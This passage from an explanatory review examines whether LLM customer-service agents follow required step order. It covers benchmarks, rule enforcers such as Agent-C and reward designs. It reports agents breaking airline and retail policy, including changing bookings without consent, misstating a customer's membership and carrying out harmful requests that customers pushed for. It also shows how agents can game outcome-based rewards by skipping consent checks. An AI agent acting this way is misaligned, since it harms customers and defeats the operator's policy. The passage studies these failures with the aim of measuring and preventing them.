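Not all corrupt successes involve order. In one case, GPT-5 looked up a customer's regular membership and then told a human colleague that she was a Gold member. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks, and their counts imply that 50 included an action or decision against the policy. A judge could detect some of these violations from one state and the action, such as offering compensation to an ineligible customer. Other categories include failures of order. GPT-5 sometimes transferred customers to a human before answering their questions, and sometimes never carried out an action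 that the customer had confirmed. The figures of 27 to 78 percent are therefore evidence that final results hide many problems, but they don't measure how often agents get the order wrong.

The researchers confirmed between 94 and 95 percent of the 131 cases, so GPT-5 raised few false alarms. They read only the flagged runs, so they couldn't tell how many violations GPT-5 missed, and it may have been more likely to miss its own violations. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different rates.

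Checking the final database can also penalise good behaviour. In another airline task, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered a new booking. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the task allowed no change to the database.

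### Writing the order down

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks every tool call before it runs. If a call would break a rule, the model has to produce another call. The rules resemble the temporal-logic formulas from earlier sections, but they can also refer to calls' inputs and results and to the current contents of the database.

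Three kinds of rule concern order. Without their conditions on inputs, they would treat runs in the orchard like this:

| Rule | Meaning | ga | aga | gg | gag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before(a, g) | Every apple has some garbage before it | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| After(g, a) | Every piece of garbage has an apple after it | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Seq(g, a) | Some apple follows some garbage | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

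"Before" suits safety rules because an agent that never takes the restricted action satisfies it. The orchard judge also wanted an apple, so the rule needs both Before(a, g) and Exists(a), which requires at least one apple.

Kamath and colleagues write a "Before" rule for identity checks. An agent may read the details of an order only if an earlier call looked up a customer by email and found the one who owns that order.

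Consent is harder to check because the customer gives it in conversation, not through a tool call. The researchers therefore add a tool called *action_confirmed*, which records the customer's approval in the history without changing the database. Like the yes-or-no entry beside the orchard map, this record lets the rule take a past event into account. But the agent itself makes this call. If it does so after misreading the customer's answer, the history will show consent the customer never gave, and Agent-C will allow the change.

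Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They measured compliance as the share of runs without a violation, and counted a run as a task success only if it both complied and completed the task.

| Model and tasks | Compliance without / with Agent-C | Task success without / with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% / 100% | 26% / 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% / 100% | 17% / 36% |
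| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% / 100% | 77% / 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% / 100% | 42% / 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% / 100% | 71% / 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% / 100% | 38% / 43% |

The 100 percent compliance is expected, because Agent-C blocks every call that would break the written rules. It confirms that the program works, but not that the rules capture everything in the airline's policy. The gains in task success are more informative, because a strict checker could have left agents stuck. Success rose for every model in the table and more than doubled for Qwen3-32B, but the gains were small for the stronger models. The share of airline runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke rules fell by 30 percentage points, while its task completion rate rose by less than 2 points.

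The difference was larger when customers tried to get the agent to break the rules. On 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in only 24 percent of runs without Agent-C. It carried out the whole harmful request in 29 percent of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

Using another language model to check compliance with the policy worked less well. With DynaGuard, which works this way, Qwen3-32B followed the policy in 77 percent of the ordinary retail runs but completed only 10 percent of the tasks, fewer than with no checker. In one run, the agent opened a customer's order without first checking who she was.

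Estimates of compliance also depend on how it is checked. Cao and colleagues' judge rated GPT-5 as following the policy in 91 percent of retail runs and 84 percent of airline runs. Kamath and colleagues' formal rules gave 92 percent for retail but only 71 percent for airline tasks. The two studies used different models to play the customers, which could account for part of the gap.

Blocking calls doesn't help every agent. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models with two milder forms of enforcement. In one, the program blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it. Average compliance rose for five models and fell slightly for two that had already been among the best. In the other, the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and compliance was lower than with no enforcement for three of the seven models. A model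 whose run is ended early can't complete its remaining required steps. The program also can't enforce a rule like "After" by blocking calls, because the agent breaks it only by stopping too early.

### Can language models judge order?

A language model that judges runs or follows a procedure has to be able to tell a good order of steps from a bad one. Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STEPBENCH* with 6,885 sets of wikiHow instructions, on subjects from baking to computers. They gave 12 models (14 configurations, counting different settings) five tasks based on these instructions, and also asked them to write complete plans from the goal alone.

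| Task | Best score | Correlation with valid full plans |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the missing last step from four options | 79% | 0.95 |
| Choose a missing step anywhere in the plan from four options | 78% | 0.85 |
| Find the wrong step in a plan | 71% | 0.93 |
| Put shuffled steps in order | 63% | 0.96 |
| Write the next step | 80% | 0.89 |

Ordering was the hardest task, even though the models received all the correct steps. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, restored the full order in 87 percent of two-step procedures but 33 percent of those with nine or more steps. Guessing would be right half the time with two steps and less than once in 300,000 times with nine, so the model did far better than chance on long procedures. Its wrong answers for these were often close to the correct order.

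The scores also understate what models can do, because an answer counted only if it matched the original order exactly. If a recipe allowed the flour and sugar to go in either order, a model that didn't choose the original order got no credit. Some of the reference procedures were probably wrong too. Three people checked each of 200 procedures, and at least two of the three accepted the procedure in only 81.5 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid full plans 92 percent of the time, which would be surprising if it had serious trouble with order in everyday tasks.

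Models that do well on the short tasks also tend to write good plans. But six of the 14 configurations belong to one model family, Qwen3, and larger models tend to be better at everything, so a correlation of 0.96 doesn't show that skill at ordering causes good planning. Two small Qwen3 models don't fit the pattern. One ordered 38 percent of procedures correctly, but only 11 percent of its plans were valid, while the other ordered 35 percent correctly and 57 percent of its plans were valid. A small language model judged the plans, and it agreed with the majority of human judges on 82.5 percent of 200 plans.

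The order of steps in wikiHow instructions mostly follows from how things work. For example, a cake has to be mixed before it can be baked. But a booking system will usually change a flight whether or not the customer has agreed, so the agent has to get consent first because a rule requires it.

Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark is closer to this. Its tasks prescribe a procedure of between 2 and 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools, and a program checks several aspects of each run separately. All seven models did worst on the order of the whole sequence. Qwen3.5-397B gave the right answer in 99 percent of runs but passed only 62 percent of the checks on overall order. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 94 and 15 percent. The researchers suspect that when following the procedure becomes laborious, models take shortcuts, such as making several calls at once that should have come one after another.

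### Rewarding the result and rewarding the steps

An *outcome reward* scores only the final result of a run, while a *process reward* scores each step, usually given the text before it. The usual argument for process rewards is that outcome rewards are sparse. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) notes that very few of an agent's runs may succeed, which leaves little to learn from, so the paper adds rewards for single turns.

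Researchers have compared rewards for final answers with rewards for individual steps in mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that the two produced about equally accurate final answers on school maths problems, but that correct reasoning also required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels for single steps in solutions to harder problems. The process reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions better than a reward model trained on final answers.

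A process reward can take the preceding text into account, so it can in principle express a rule about order. For example, it could give 1 point for changing a booking after the customer has agreed and 0 for making the same change earlier. But many process rewards don't use the earlier steps this way. *AdaReasoner* (2026) scores each tool call on its format, the tool's name and the inputs, then averages the scores. If each call's score depends only on the call itself, shuffling the calls doesn't change the average, just as ga and ag had equal returns in the orchard.

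Labels that predict the final result have a related weakness. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of reaching the correct database entry whether or not it checks the customer's identity. Such a label gives no credit for the check. Asking for consent may even be scored as a mistake, because the customer could refuse the change.

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* reports that small rewards for calls that only read data interfered with training. Its method therefore adjusts the reward for each kind of call according to how well that kind distinguishes successful runs from failed ones, and read-only calls end up with a reward of zero. This makes sense if the goal is a correct database, but an identity check may be a read-only call. In that case, the agent gets no reward for the check unless it is also one of the task's reference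 actions.

Even a process reward that scores step order correctly doesn't enforce it, because the agent can make up for a lost point elsewhere. Suppose a correct final entry earns 5 points and a change without consent loses 1. If three customers in ten give up when they hear about the fee, asking first earns 3.5 points on average, while changing the booking without asking earns 4. A larger penalty would help, and so would multiplying the scores, as Cao and colleagues do. *AdaReasoner* does this for formatting, where one error sets the whole run's reward to zero.

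Omissions are another difficulty. If the agent promises to cancel a booking and never does, no single call is wrong. The reward function has to apply the penalty at the end of the run, so it must track which actions the agent still has to take.

Some methods compare the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. In *Klear-AgentForge*, a turn earns 1 point only if the call matches the reference exactly. This imposes an order, but the method uses it only for tasks with one known correct sequence. *EnvFactory* (2026) points out that valid runs often differ, for example because an agent can look up two unrelated facts in either order. Its reward combines similarity to a reference sequence, correctness of the final database and a penalty for length. If the first two count equally and similarity is the share of matching calls, a run that omits one of four calls but reaches the correct final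 database still scores 0.875 out of 1 before the length penalty, whether the missing call was an identity check or a harmless lookup.

### Training agents to follow a procedure

Recent work on training tool-using agents mostly reports whether they complete more tasks, which doesn't show whether they follow the required order. *CM2* (2026) uses a checklist of criteria to reward whole conversations. Its model scored 8 points higher on τ²-bench and 12 points higher on ToolSandbox, both tests of tool use, than a model trained only to imitate examples. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) trains agents without requiring correct final answers. A language model judges whether the agent made all the necessary tool calls, and the agent loses points for repeated or faulty calls. This comes closer to judging procedure than checking the final answer does, but an agent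 can still make every necessary call in the wrong order.

Other work tests the reward models themselves. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) measures how well process reward models distinguish good steps from bad ones in tool use. Larger and more capable models did better, but they also needed specialised training. These tests mainly measure the reward models' judgements, not the behaviour of agents trained with them.

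Elkoussy and Perez, by contrast, train an agent on a compliance score and report its compliance afterwards. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

$$C=1-\frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

The score makes up half of the reward. The correct answer counts for a quarter, and similarity to a reference run for the other quarter. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 simple tasks and then compared it with the same model before training:

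| Test | Correct answers, before / after | Average compliance, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures of a kind not used in training (39 tasks) | 8% / 46% | 0.63 / 0.80 |
| Familiar procedures with new tool names (39 tasks) | 23% / 62% | 0.65 / 0.77 |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13% / 57% | 0.56 / 0.78 |

The gains on unfamiliar procedures suggest that the model learned something general about following instructions in order, rather than just memorising particular sequences. In the full benchmark, part of the gain comes from ending pointless loops, since the average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9. On the unfamiliar procedures, that average barely changed, so ending loops can't explain the improvement there.

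It is less clear which part of the reward was responsible. The model learned from correct answers and reference runs as well as from the rules, and comparing it with an untrained model doesn't separate these effects. Training the same model on correct answers alone would show how much the compliance score adds. The evidence also comes from one small model using artificial tools, and the tests with unfamiliar procedures or tool names had only 39 tasks each.

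An average compliance of 0.80 in Elkoussy and Perez's scoring is different from 80 percent compliance in Kamath and colleagues' tests of Agent-C, because the first gives partial credit and the second is the share of runs that broke no rule. If the consent rule had a weight of 2 out of a total of 10, an agent that never asked for consent but kept every other rule would have an average compliance of 0.80, even though every run broke a rule that the customer would care about.

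In the benchmark, a program derives the rules from a correct run. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that in real use experts would have to write them and that a mistake in a rule would affect both the compliance scores and the training. If the experts omit the rule about consent, an agent can get a perfect compliance score without asking for consent.
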